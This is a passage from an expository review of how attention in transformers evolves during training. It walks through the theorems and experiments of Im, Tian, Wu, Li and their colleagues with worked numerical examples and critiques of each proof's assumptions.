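Neither result depends on the growth of a random difference between tokens. In the equation dx/dt = μx + h, where x is the difference between two tokens, the corpus makes h nonzero as soon as the output and value weights have moved. Training from zero on the same text produces the same rows every time.

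The theorem gives the same Q for every layer, so the first update gives them all the same attention preferences. Differences between layers come from smaller terms that the formula leaves out, and they become important only later.

### Where frequency enters

Token frequency affects the updates in several ways. B(i, j) contains P(i), so the output weights change faster for common words. S(i, j) contains the frequencies of both words. Φ(i, j) is based on the probability that i and j occur in the same text, which is higher when either is common. Q adds up every occurrence of the query token. If one word occurs ten times as often as another in otherwise similar contexts, its row in Q is about ten times as large, and its attention moves away from uniform about ten times as fast.

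The subtracted terms remove only a little of this effect of frequency, because they assume that all M next words are equally likely, and real word frequencies are far from equal. If words i and j are unrelated, Φ(i, j) is (P(i) − 1/M) P(j). In a vocabulary of 3,000 words, 1/M is about 0.0003, so if word i makes up 1 per cent of the text, the correction removes only about 3 per cent of the effect.

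Suppose, as an extreme case, that every word is drawn independently, so no word predicts any other. The score of key token j for next word y is then proportional to (P(y) − 1/M) P(j). Averaged over the next words, this is a positive number times P(j), unless all words are equally frequent. The first update would therefore raise the attention logits of the most common words, even though they carry no information about what comes next. This still lowers the loss slightly, because attending to common words raises the scores of common words in general, and the model has not yet fully learned how frequent each word is.

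In real text, the first update combines this general preference with specific associations, such as the one between "pond" and "fish". The corpus determines which of the two dominates for a given query token. The formula favours a rare key token only if its association with the next word is strong enough to make up for its low frequency.

### How small the first updates are

With a learning rate of 0.005, the numbers that multiply the statistics after five steps are very different in size:

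| Weights | Corpus statistic | Multiplier | Value after 5 steps | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | B | sη | 0.025 | 0.0019 |
| Value | Φ and B combined | C(s,2) η² | 0.00025 | 0.00019 |
| Attention | Q | [3·C(s,4) + 2·C(s,3)] η⁴ | 0.00000002 | 0.000025 |

The output multiplier is a hundred times the value multiplier and about a million times the attention multiplier. They fall in this order because they contain different powers of η. The attention gradient contains the output weights, which contribute one factor of η, and the value weights, which contribute two. The attention step itself adds a fourth factor.

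No entry of Q is larger than 1, so by this formula every attention logit is within about 0.00000002 of zero after five steps. Attention is still effectively uniform. The rows for different tokens already favour different words, but the difference visibly affects attention weights only after much more training.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem holds for a limited number of steps:

s ≤ (1/η) · min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

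where L is the number of layers. The model Im and colleagues trained had sequences of T = 200 words and L = 3 layers. The smaller of the two terms is then 1/36, or 0.028, which at a learning rate of 0.005 allows five steps. At 0.05, the other learning rate they used, the limit is 0.56, so the theorem doesn't cover even the first step.

Within those five steps, the guarantee for attention is too loose to be informative. The last column of the table bounds the distance between the actual weights and the formula, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. For attention, this bound is about 1,160 times the multiplier of Q. The inequalities in the proof imply that the size of Q, measured the same way, is at most 4. The permitted error is therefore at least 290 times the predicted update, and the bound would hold even if the model's attention had not changed at all.

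The bound for the value weights has a similar problem. It would be smaller than the predicted update only if the size of B exceeded 0.375. That would require two next-word pairs drawn at random from the text to be identical at least 14 per cent of the time, far more often than in ordinary text. For the output weights, a match rate of 0.6 per cent would be enough.

A smaller learning rate η tightens the guarantee, because the error bound for attention shrinks as η⁵, while the predicted update shrinks only as η⁴. After five steps, the bound could fall below the update only if η were under about 0.00002. The theorem allows this when the weights start at zero, but its version for random initial weights requires η to be at least 1/T, which is 0.005 here. For this model, that version also requires the initial weights to have a standard deviation of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 0.02 in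 the usual GPT recipe.

The proof therefore shows which statistics appear first in the limit of very little training. At the learning rates used in the experiments, the evidence that attention follows the formula comes from measurements.

### The measurements on TinyStories

Im and colleagues removed every TinyStories story that contained a word outside the dataset's 3,000 most common. They trained the three-layer model on 65,536 of the remaining stories, each cut to 201 words, in batches of 2,048. One pass through the data, or epoch, took 32 steps, so the full run of 100 epochs took 3,200.

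At regular intervals they measured the cosine similarity between each weight matrix and its formula. Cosine similarity treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Two unrelated random matrices with nine million entries each, the size used here, would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.0003 of zero.

At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest similarity over the 100 epochs was 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for the value weights and 0.9985 for the output weights. The agreement lasted hundreds of times as many steps as the theorem covers. At 0.05, where training goes further, similarity was still at least 0.9 for all the matrices after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, where 8.00 is the loss when all 3,000 words have equal probability.

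These results are strong evidence for the pattern of the weights, but they don't show whether attention grows as slowly as the factor η⁴ implies, because cosine similarity ignores overall size. They also come from a model that matches the theorem closely, with fixed codes for its words and a separate logit for each pair. Im and colleagues made a further comparison with Pythia, a family of language models with a more typical design.

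Another experiment tested how much the model's loss depends on the predicted patterns. The researchers took the model trained at the higher learning rate, removed the part of one weight matrix that was proportional to its formula, left the rest in place and measured the loss again. Removing that part of the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than guessing uniformly. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, depending on the layer. Removing it from an attention matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012.

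Even after 100 epochs, the model predicted almost as well without the attention pattern that the formula describes. It had learned mainly from next-word pairs and from a nearly uniform average of the context. The formula correctly describes the direction in which attention first moves, but this early movement improves the predictions only slightly. The importance of attention in a fully trained model must come from further growth along this direction or from later changes that the formula doesn't include.

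The text was also simpler than most. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories with words that a typical three-year-old would understand. To make the stories more varied, each story had to include three words drawn at random from a list of about 1,500. The stories have ordinary grammar and plots, unlike the symbol strings and Markov chains in most theoretical work, but people didn't write them. Excluding every story with a less common word also removed the rare tokens for which frequency should matter most. In a second run with 10,000 word pieces instead of whole words, the lowest similarities over 10 epochs were 0.9999 for attention and 0.998 for the output weights. The result therefore doesn't depend on the small vocabulary of whole words.

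### Models that learn their embeddings

Real transformers learn their token embeddings together with their other weights. Two tokens with similar embeddings have similar queries and keys, so a change in attention for one also affects the other. The fixed codes in the theorem rule this out. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) points out this gap and studies how embeddings develop from a small initialisation.

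They find a similar order in embeddings, which first reflect which answers go with a token regardless of the other tokens present, and only later reflect combinations of the token with its context. In a model that learned to add numbers, for example, the embeddings of the numbers first lined up by size and later separated into odd and even. The explanation resembles the one for attention. Terms that involve more context tokens multiply more embeddings together, and because embeddings are small at first, these terms start out much smaller. As the embeddings grow, this difference in size disappears and the contextual statistics begin to shape the embeddings too.

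## Why would attention come to favour distinctive tokens over common ones?

The word "the" comes before almost every other word in English, so finding it in a text hardly helps to predict what comes next. A rarer word such as "bowl" helps much more. The formula for the first few updates doesn't settle which word ends up with more attention, because it applies only while the output weights are still close to zero. In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed a simplified transformer through the rest of training. In their model, attention moves away from tokens that appear before many different next tokens and towards tokens that appear before only one. Among the latter, it increasingly favours those with the highest co-occurrence.

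### The model and its data

The model has one attention layer with a single head, followed by a layer of output weights. Each pair of query token i and key token j has its own attention logit z_ij, and each pair of context token and next token has its own output weight. All attention logits and output weights start at zero.

Tian and colleagues make three main assumptions: the model has no information about position, so the order of the context is irrelevant; texts are so long that each token's share of the text equals its probability; and the output weights learn much faster than attention. The query token also cannot attend to itself. Before applying the output weights, the model rescales the vector of attention weights to length one, which is a simple form of the normalisation in real transformers.

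Each text in the data is generated starting with the next token, which is equally likely to be any of K possible tokens. The next token determines the query token directly before it. The remaining context tokens are independent random draws, with probabilities that also depend on the next token. When several next tokens share a query token, the model needs the rest of the context to tell them apart.

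A context token that appears with only one next token is a distinct token, and one that appears with several is a common token. Take the query token "hot", which either "soup" or "day" can follow:

| Context token | Share of text before "hot soup" | Share of text before "hot day" |
|---|---|---|
| bowl | 0.4 | 0 |
| spoon | 0.2 | 0 |
| sun | 0 | 0.4 |
| beach | 0 | 0.2 |
| the | 0.4 | 0.4 |

"The" is the only common token here, and the other four are distinct.

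### Why distinct tokens gain attention and a common token loses it

At the start, the attention weights equal the shares in the table. Before "hot soup", they form a list of length √(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.6. Rescaling to length one gives f = 2/3 for "bowl", 1/3 for "spoon" and 2/3 for "the". The corresponding list before "hot day", f′, has 2/3 for "sun", 1/3 for "beach" and 2/3 for "the". The overlap of the two contexts is

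s = Σ_j f_j f′_j

Only "the" appears in both, so s = 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The push on each attention logit then follows in three steps.

1. The output weights learn to tell the two contexts apart, which means subtracting part of what they share. In a text before "soup", the contribution c_j of token j to the correct answer becomes proportional to f_j − b f′_j. The number b is positive and, with only two next tokens, equal to s.
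2. Raising the logit of token j gives it more attention, and the rescaling to length one then shrinks every entry a little. The net effect on the correct answer's score is f_j (c_j − f_j Σ_k f_k c_k). This is the general gradient on an attention logit, adjusted for the rescaling.
3. Inserting the contributions from step 1 makes the push proportional to b f_j (s f_j − f′_j).

For a distinct token, f′_j is zero, so the push is b s f_j², which is always positive. If a single common token causes all the overlap, then s = f_j f′_j and that token's push is −b s (1 − f_j²), which is negative unless the token already has all the attention.

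If we leave out the shared factor b, texts before "soup" raise the logit of "bowl" by 0.198 and that of "spoon" by 0.049, and lower that of "the" by 0.247. Texts before "day" lower the logit of "the" by another 0.247, so it falls two and a half times as fast as the logit of "bowl" rises.

The common token loses attention because it makes the two contexts more similar. If the contexts did not overlap, s and b would be zero and training would not shift attention in either direction. Uniform attention would then be enough for the output weights to separate "soup" from "day".

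### How a lead in co-occurrence grows

"Bowl" has twice the co-occurrence of "spoon" but gets four times the push, because the push on a distinct token grows with the square of f_j. As "bowl" gains attention, its f_j also rises, which widens the gap between how fast the two tokens gain attention.

The equation for this has an exact solution. Let p_j be the share of token j in the text before "soup". At any moment f_j is proportional to p_j exp(z_ij), so the ratio of the two speeds is the square of the ratio of these products. Collecting everything about one token on each side and integrating from a zero start gives

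(1 − exp(−2z_bowl)) / p_bowl² = (1 − exp(−2z_spoon)) / p_spoon²

where both logits belong to the query token "hot". Tian and colleagues define the relative gain r as the squared ratio of the two attention weights, minus one. The solution then becomes

r(t) = r(0) · exp(2z_bowl(t))

The exponential is the growth factor. With co-occurrences of 0.4 and 0.2, the initial relative gain is 2² − 1 = 3. When the growth factor reaches 4, the relative gain is 4 × 3 = 12. The squared ratio of the weights is then 12 + 1 = 13, so the ratio has risen from 2 to about 3.6.

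The attention weights of all three tokens before "hot soup" follow from the same equations, because the pushes on the logits of one query token always add up to zero:

| Growth factor of "bowl" | bowl | spoon | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 59% | 22% | 18% |
| 4 | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| 10 | 83% | 15% | 2% |

Most of the attention that "bowl" gains comes from "the". "Spoon" gains a little attention at first and then loses some to "bowl", even though its own logit never falls. Under the solution, the logit of "spoon" stays below 0.144 however large the logit of "bowl" becomes. This limit would be higher for a token whose co-occurrence was closer to that of "bowl". With a co-occurrence of 0.39 against 0.4, it is 1.5.

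With more than two distinct tokens, those with the lowest co-occurrence fall behind first, because their initial relative gain is the least favourable. This order holds only if all common tokens are losing attention at the same time. Tian and colleagues compare the process to an algorithm that scans the tokens and drops them one after another, hence the "scan" in their paper's title. Even if ten context tokens are relevant to the prediction, attention may concentrate on one or two.

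### Why the growth slows down

If the pushes stayed strong, the token with the highest co-occurrence would eventually take nearly all the attention. They weaken for two reasons.

The first is that the prediction error shrinks towards zero. The push on every attention logit contains a factor γ, which is roughly the prediction error multiplied by the lead x, the amount by which the correct token's score exceeds every other token's. This product starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero as the error disappears.

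With a vocabulary of M tokens, the error is (M − 1)/(M − 1 + exp(x)). If each training step uses one text, a given next token comes up about once every K steps. Each time it does, x grows by about η times the error, where η is the learning rate of the output weights. The error starts close to 1, so x grows steadily at first. The correct token reaches a probability of one half when x is about ln M, which takes slightly more than K ln(M)/η steps. After about 2K ln(M)/η steps, x grows only logarithmically and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

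For K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 1, this formula gives 138 steps. A correction term in the proof raises the exact threshold to about 180, but the decline is well under way by then:

| Step | Lead x | Prediction error | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| 56 | 5.4 | 0.82 | 4.4 |
| 138 | 8.6 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 0.011 | 0.13 |

The second reason is that the contexts nearly stop overlapping. As the common token loses attention, the overlap s shrinks, and the push on a distinct token shrinks with both s and b. In the soup example, s falls from 0.44 to 0.01 by the time the growth factor reaches 4, and this drop alone makes the push on "bowl" more than a thousand times weaker.

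Tian and colleagues combine both effects in an estimate for the case of one common token and one query token. The growth factor rises at most in proportion to time before the slowdown, and at most in proportion to the logarithm of time afterwards. If attention and the output weights have the same learning rate, the factor in the example with 1,000 tokens is at most about 38 at step 138, 53 at step 1,380 and 63 at step 13,800. This slowdown is the "snap", in which attention looks frozen but still moves. The abstract in the conference listing of *Scan and Snap* describes the process as stopping, but under the theorem the growth factor has no upper limit as training continues. The estimate is rougher than the rest of the analysis because it treats the lengths used for rescaling as constant while attention becomes more concentrated.

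As in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's model, a higher learning rate for the output weights leaves attention more spread out, and a higher rate for attention makes it more selective. Raising both rates in proportion does not change the estimated growth at the slowdown, but the slowdown comes earlier, so attention has had longer to concentrate by any given late step.

### Random starts and multiple heads

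When the logits start at small random values instead of zero, a token's initial lead depends on p_j exp(z_ij(0)) instead of p_j alone. Suppose two distinct tokens have co-occurrences of 0.30 and 0.29. An initial logit difference of 0.034 in favour of the second puts it ahead, and its lead then grows under the same equations.

In the usual GPT recipe, initial logits are typically about 0.3 above or below zero, so two of them typically differ by about 0.4. By a rough calculation, the token with a co-occurrence of 0.29 would start ahead in about 47 per cent of heads. A token with a co-occurrence of 0.2 would start ahead of one with 0.4 in only about 5 per cent. Which token attention comes to favour therefore depends mainly on the data when the co-occurrences clearly differ, and on chance when they are nearly equal.

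Tian and colleagues suggest this helps explain why transformers use multiple heads. Each head starts from different random weights, so one might combine the tokens that rank first, third and fifth in co-occurrence, while another combines a different set.

However, the suggestion treats each head as if it trained alone. Heads in the same layer jointly reduce one prediction error, so what one head learns changes what remains for the others to learn. Random differences between heads can also only partly replace learning. Han and Ghoshdastidar study a model that must detect one symbol from an alphabet of d symbols without training its attention. The model can succeed with d heads if each attends to a different symbol from the start. But if it has fewer heads than a constant times √d, there is always some symbol it fails to detect, at least when the output weights stay below a set size.

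### Tests on synthetic data and Wikipedia text

In their simplest experiment, Tian and colleagues used 30 context tokens and two possible next tokens. Ten context tokens were common to both next tokens, and each next token had ten distinct tokens of its own, with co-occurrence rising from the first to the tenth. They trained the model on texts of 128 tokens, with its weights starting at zero. When the learning rates for attention and the output weights were both 1, attention concentrated on the distinct tokens with the highest co-occurrence, as the theory predicts. When they raised the learning rate of the output weights to 10, training converged faster and attention remained more spread out.

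This result doesn't depend on the exact conditions of the proof. The theory assumes that the output weights learn much faster than attention, but the first run used equal rates. That run also had ten common tokens, whereas the main theorem covers only one.

On a larger synthetic dataset, the researchers measured the entropy of attention over the distinct tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the attention and highest when all tokens share it equally. Entropy fell when they raised the learning rate of attention. It rose with the learning rate of the output weights, but only once that rate was more than about twice the rate for attention. Below this ratio, the assumption that the output weights learn much faster than attention no longer holds.

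Replacing ordinary gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, changed the result. On the 30-token data, attention then settled on different subsets of the distinct tokens depending on whether the shared learning rate was 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The theory does not explain this, which matters because Adam and its variants are the standard choice for training language models.

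Tian and colleagues also trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These models had ordinary embeddings and query and key matrices. Attention in the first layer became concentrated and then almost stopped changing, even at a constant learning rate. In one-layer models, higher learning rates led to lower entropy, meaning more concentrated attention. Both findings fit the theory, but they don't show whether attention moved from common tokens to distinct ones, and many other mechanisms could also make it concentrate. It was also unclear how to set separate learning rates for the two layers with ordinary matrices, so the predicted effect of the ratio of those rates remained untested on real text.

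### Where the proof stops

The proof that common tokens lose attention is simple only when there is one common token. When there are several, Tian and colleagues prove it in a highly symmetric case with three conditions, none of which real text satisfies: all texts have the same query token, every next token has a matching set of distinct tokens with the same probabilities, and each common token is equally likely before every next token.

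Outside the symmetric case, a common token can gain attention. Suppose "bowl" also makes up 5 per cent of the text before "hot day", and "the" makes up 35 per cent instead of 40. "Bowl" is now a common token by definition, but the same equation still gives its logit a total push of about +0.09, compared with +0.20 before. A token can appear in a few unrelated contexts and still be useful, depending on how unevenly it is spread over the next tokens. The strict division into common and distinctive tokens is therefore a simplification. *JoMA*, the follow-up paper by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), replaces it with a graded measure and extends the analysis to nonlinear layers, which can make attention widen again.

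Whether a token counts as distinct also depends on which next tokens the model has to tell apart. "Bowl" might appear before both "hot soup" and "breakfast cereal". It would then count as common in the original model, even though it separates "soup" from "day" after "hot". Most transformers have a residual connection, which passes the query token's own representation on to the output. Tian and colleagues sketch how, with this connection, mainly next tokens that share a query token would compete, so "bowl" would again count as distinct for "hot".

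Another limitation is that the proof uses a modified gradient for the output weights. When the model learns from a text that ends in "soup", the ordinary gradient also changes its scores for "day" texts, because the contexts overlap. The modified gradient removes this side effect. Tian and colleagues argue that if all pairs of contexts have the same overlap s, the ordinary gradient has the same effect as the modified one with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − s. However, their calculation treats every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, which conflicts with the assumption elsewhere that M is much larger than K². For unequal overlaps, they show only that the modification is small when the overlaps are small.

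The proof works only if the overlaps are small. A certain measure of overlap must be below 1/K but at least 6/√M, where K is the number of possible next tokens and M is the vocabulary size. This is possible only if M is greater than 36K². With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K can be at most 37, while a real language model has to choose between thousands of next tokens. Tian and colleagues' own simulation, which uses 10 next tokens and a vocabulary of 1,000, doesn't meet the condition either.

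The proof also treats attention as fixed while solving the equation for the output weights, then substitutes the solution into the equation for attention. This is accurate only if attention changes much more slowly than the output weights. In ordinary training, the output weights do tend to change first, but attention can start to change soon after.

Finally, whether a token counts as distinct depends on the size of the dataset. Any word that occurs only once in the training text is distinct by definition, even if it appeared there by coincidence. With more data, many such words would turn out to be common. Tian and colleagues conclude that larger datasets should reduce this kind of misplaced attention.

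### A related result with learned embeddings

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different setup. Its model classifies texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. A special classification token attends to all the words, and the word embeddings are learned. The output weights are fixed, so the result doesn't depend on them learning faster than attention.

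What matters for a word s is its signed frequency:

α_s = (occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / (all words in the dataset)

In 1,000 reviews of 100 words each, a word that occurs 60 times in positive reviews and 10 times in negative ones has a signed frequency of (60 − 10)/100,000, or 0.0005. A word that occurs 900 times in each has a signed frequency of zero, so it counts as irrelevant even though it is more common. Wu and colleagues prove that a single gradient step moves each word's embedding along the output vector by an amount proportional to the word's signed frequency, α_s, apart from a small error.

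They then freeze the word embeddings and train only the classification token, assuming that every text contains exactly one word that occurs only in texts of its own class and that all other words have a signed frequency of zero. If the direction of the classification token's embedding converges, attention selects all of these informative words. It may also select some irrelevant words, but never all of them, and under a further condition it selects no irrelevant words. Attention on the words it does not select tends to zero.

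The proof requires an enormous first step, with a step size of at least 40 billion for 1,000 reviews of 100 words. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained all the embeddings in the ordinary way on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. The more unevenly a word was divided between positive and negative reviews, the higher its attention logit tended to be. This also held in a two-layer model.

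These experiments can't show what happens to the most common words, because Wu and colleagues followed the usual practice of removing words such as "the" from the reviews before training. Theoretical predictions for such words are also mixed, since attention first moves towards the most frequent token in the model of Chen and colleagues.

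## Does attention keep narrowing, or does it widen again?

In *Scan and Snap*, where the model has no nonlinear layer after attention, attention keeps moving towards the distinct token with the highest co-occurrence, but more and more slowly. Tian and colleagues added a nonlinear layer in *JoMA* and concluded that attention first narrows and later widens. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a different one-layer model in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* and proved that its attention narrows indefinitely, although not always to a single token.

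### Attention logits and the next layer's weights

In most transformers, the output of attention passes through a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each hidden unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The central result of *JoMA* is that the attention logits can be calculated from the weights of these hidden units.

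For a query token i and a hidden unit, let v_j be the unit's weight for context token j, and let b_j be the amount of token j in the attention output. Let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's weighted sum, so g is positive when a larger sum would lower the loss.

1. The weight v_j changes at the rate E[g b_j], where E is the average over texts.
2. Suppose attention multiplies each token's share of the text by exp(z_ij) but skips the division that makes softmax weights sum to one. A small rise in z_ij then raises b_j in proportion to b_j itself, and raises the unit's sum by v_j times as much. So z_ij changes at the rate v_j E[g b_j].
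3. The logit's rate of change is therefore v_j times that of the weight, which is exactly how fast v_j²/2 changes.

If both start at zero and have the same learning rate, then z_ij = v_j²/2 throughout training. With several hidden units, the logit is the sum of their halved squares. Because the logit depends on the square, a token that counts strongly against a feature gains as much attention as one that counts equally strongly for it.

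Softmax makes tokens compete, which adds a second term:

z_ij = ½ Σ_k (v_kj² − b̄_j Σ_m v_km²)

Here k runs over hidden units, m over context tokens, and b̄_j is token j's average share of attention. With a single hidden unit, a token's logit rises above zero only if its share of the squared weights exceeds its average share of attention. Suppose "bowl", "spoon" and "the" have squared weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and average attention shares of 40, 20 and 40 per cent. Their logits are then +0.25, −0.055 and −0.195. "The" falls furthest because it gets a lot of attention but has a very small squared weight.

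The softmax formula also assumes that the average shares b̄_j stay constant during training and that a text's attention pattern is uncorrelated with the push its tokens exert on the weights. The first assumption is awkward for a theory about how attention changes. Still, in simulations with linear hidden units, the formula's logits correlated strongly with the actual ones, while neither of the formula's two terms did so on its own.

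### One token wins in the linear case

If the hidden unit is linear and the push g does not change during training, each token has a constant driving force

Δ_j = E[g x_j]

where x_j is the token's share of the text. This graded measure, which replaces the division into common and distinct tokens, equals the token's average frequency times the average push in texts where it occurs. A token that makes up 40 per cent of the text with an average push of 0.01 has a driving force of 0.004. One that makes up only 2 per cent but has an average push of 0.5 has a driving force of 0.01, more than twice as much.

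Going back to attention without the softmax division, the weight obeys

dv_j/dt = Δ_j exp(v_j²/2)

A larger weight brings more attention, and more attention makes the weight grow faster. Moving the exponential to the left and integrating from zero gives, for any two tokens a and b,

erf(v_a/√2) / Δ_a = erf(v_b/√2) / Δ_b

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The paper prints erf(v/2) here, but its derivative is proportional to exp(−v²/4), which does not fit the equation. erf(v/√2) fits because its derivative is proportional to exp(−v²/2).

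Suppose token a has twice the driving force of token b. As v_a grows without limit, its error function approaches 1, so b's error function approaches 1/2 and v_b approaches 0.67 (0.95 with the misprinted formula). The logit of b therefore never exceeds 0.23, while the logit of a has no upper limit.

| Time elapsed | Weight of a | Weight of b | Growth in the ratio of their attention |
|---|---|---|---|
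| 38% | 0.5 | 0.24 | ×1.1 |
| 68% | 1 | 0.44 | ×1.5 |
| 95% | 2 | 0.64 | ×6 |
| 99.7% | 3 | 0.67 | ×72 |

The first column is a percentage because, under this equation, the weight of a becomes infinite at a finite time, about 1.25/Δ_a. No real model does this, because the push weakens as the prediction error shrinks, whereas the equation holds it constant. The final ranking is the same as in *Scan and Snap*, but the timing is not realistic.

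### Why weaker tokens can catch up

With a nonlinear hidden unit, the driving force changes as the unit learns. A ReLU unit learns only from texts that activate it. Tian and colleagues assume that the texts form clusters and that one cluster comes to dominate what the unit learns. They also hold the unit's weight vector at length one. Close to the end point, the equation becomes

dv_j/dt ∝ (μ_j − v_j) exp(v_j²/2)

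where μ_j is proportional to how often token j occurs in that cluster. Every token now has a finite target, and the push on its weight fades as the weight approaches it. The exponential still favours strong tokens, so they arrive first. Weak tokens continue to grow after that, and attention spreads out again.

Fixing the length of the weight vector is enough to give even a linear unit finite targets, so the nonlinearity is not their only source. In an appendix section labelled tentative, Tian and colleagues look for finite end points without this constraint. When one cluster pushes a ReLU unit's sum up and another pushes it down, they find such points only for some ratios of the two forces.

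The theorem on timing compares how fast tokens close the gap to their targets. Late in training, the ratio of the speeds for tokens a and b approaches exp(μ_a²/2)/exp(μ_b²/2). Since the targets form a vector of length one, none exceeds 1, and the ratio is at most e^0.5, about 1.65. For the same reason, a single hidden unit cannot produce a logit above 0.5, so attention hardly narrows. Integrating the equation with targets of 0.9 and 0.44 shows no visible widening afterward.

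The rebound becomes noticeable when targets are larger, as they could be where many hidden units add to the same logit. With targets of 3 and 1, the ratio of the stronger token's attention to the weaker one's first grows to about 78 times its starting value, by which time the stronger token has practically reached its target and the weaker one is just over halfway. As the weaker token catches up, the ratio falls to 55 times its starting value. The theorem therefore establishes the order of learning but not that attention widens by much.

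Tian and colleagues also suggest why late widening could be useful in a model with several layers. They describe text as a tree in which hidden topics generate subtopics, and the lowest subtopics generate tokens. Tokens that share a nearby branch often occur together. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability that one token appears given another is about 1 − H/L, where L is the depth of the tree and H is the number of levels up to their common branch. In a ten-level tree, this probability is 0.9 for tokens whose branches meet one level up and 0.2 for tokens whose branches meet eight levels up. A layer that first attends to closely related tokens can form a feature for their subtopic, and the next layer can then combine subtopics. If the first layer attended to distantly related tokens from the start, it would link tokens that are better connected through higher layers.

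They tested part of this with three-layer transformers on artificial data from such trees. In the settings with 20 classes, the hidden unit that best matched each hidden topic correlated with it at 0.96 to 1.00 on average in the lowest layer and 0.68 to 0.81 in the next. So the hidden units learned the tree, but the correlations don't show the order in which attention changed.

### Narrowing and widening in trained models

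Tian and colleagues trained models on WikiText-2 and the larger WikiText-103 with a learning rate of 0.0001. In one-layer models, the entropy of attention fell and then rose again, much as the nonlinear equation predicts. In deeper models, the top layers followed a similar curve, but the pattern was suppressed in the bottom layers. They attribute the suppression to interactions between layers, which their single-layer equations leave out.

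The rebound also depended on the learning rate. At high rates, attention became extremely concentrated. The runs in which attention narrowed and then widened had the lowest validation loss. This is consistent with the idea that widening helps, but a badly chosen learning rate can raise the loss for many other reasons.

Tian and colleagues then examined saved checkpoints of larger language models, OPT (2.7 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion). Attention entropy also fell and rose in these models, but less markedly. This pattern was clearer in the stable rank of the MLP's first weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions the matrix uses. Stable rank fell and recovered in top layers but only fell in bottom layers. They consider it the more reliable measure because it doesn't depend on which text the model reads. But it measures attention only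 indirectly, through a relation they proved for a single layer under strong assumptions. The evidence that attention widens again is therefore good for small models but weak for larger ones.

### A priority order among tokens

Li and colleagues study a model that has to pick out the correct next token from the context, where it always appears. They fix the output weights so that the score of each possible next token equals the total attention on that token. They train only the attention parameters, and the loss is −ln of the correct token's score.

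Each query token has a token-priority graph, built from the training texts that end in that token. For each of these texts, the graph has an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the text. An arrow from one token to another means that the first was the correct next token in a text containing both.

Take a vocabulary of "red", "blue" and "then", with "then" as the query token, and two training texts:

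- "red blue then", followed by "red"
- "blue then", followed by "blue"

The first text gives arrows from "red" to "blue" and "then", and the second gives an arrow from "blue" to "then". No arrows lead back, so the tokens have a strict order: "red", "blue", "then". The model predicts perfectly in the limit if the logits follow this order and the gaps between them grow to infinity.

Many sets of logits have the right order. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent moves towards a particular one, the smallest set in which each token lies at least 1 above every token it has priority over. "Smallest" means that the sum of squares is as low as possible. If the embeddings are at right angles and have length one, the logits in the example are 1, 0 and −1. Training multiplies these by a factor C that grows without limit:

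| C | red | blue | then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

Finding the smallest weights that achieve a given gap is equivalent to finding the largest gap that weights of a given size can achieve. A support vector machine uses this principle to separate two groups of data by the widest possible margin. Tarzanagh and colleagues showed in 2023 that attention trained for classification can converge to such a maximum-margin solution, with the selected tokens on one side and the rest on the other. Li and colleagues extended the idea to next-token prediction, where the token that should come first can differ between texts.

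Suppose "red blue then" occurs four times, followed by "red" three times and by "blue" once. Arrows now run both ways between "red" and "blue", so neither has strict priority. They form a strongly connected component, meaning each can be reached from the other by following arrows. Both still have priority over "then". The growing part of the logits becomes 1/3 for "red", 1/3 for "blue" and −2/3 for "then", so attention on "then" goes to zero.

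A finite part determines how "red" and "blue" share the attention. Since the model's score for each answer equals that answer's share of attention, the loss is lowest when the shares match how often each answer occurs, 75 and 25 per cent. This requires a logit gap of ln 3, about 1.1, and widening it further would raise the loss. Attention keeps narrowing to a group of tokens but stays spread out within the group.

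A single exception can therefore change the value that attention converges to. If "red" is the answer in 999 cases out of 1,000, attention on "red" converges to 99.9 per cent instead of 100. If there are no exceptions, how often each text occurs does not affect the final direction of the logits.

Li and colleagues tested the result on 100 small random datasets, each with a vocabulary of six tokens and six texts of four tokens. After 4,000 steps, the average correlation between the learned attention matrix and the predicted direction was about 0.987, and the finite part was within 0.01 of its predicted value. When the data contained only strict orders, the correlation exceeded 0.99. These experiments tested the theorem in its own setting, and they rescaled each gradient step to a fixed size to make the logits grow faster.

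The guarantee also depends on the loss and the output weights. Under the original assumptions, the loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With a squared loss or less restricted output weights, gradient descent sometimes settled on tokens other than those the priority graph prescribes. Attention still narrowed in these runs, but not necessarily to the best tokens.

### Why the answers differ

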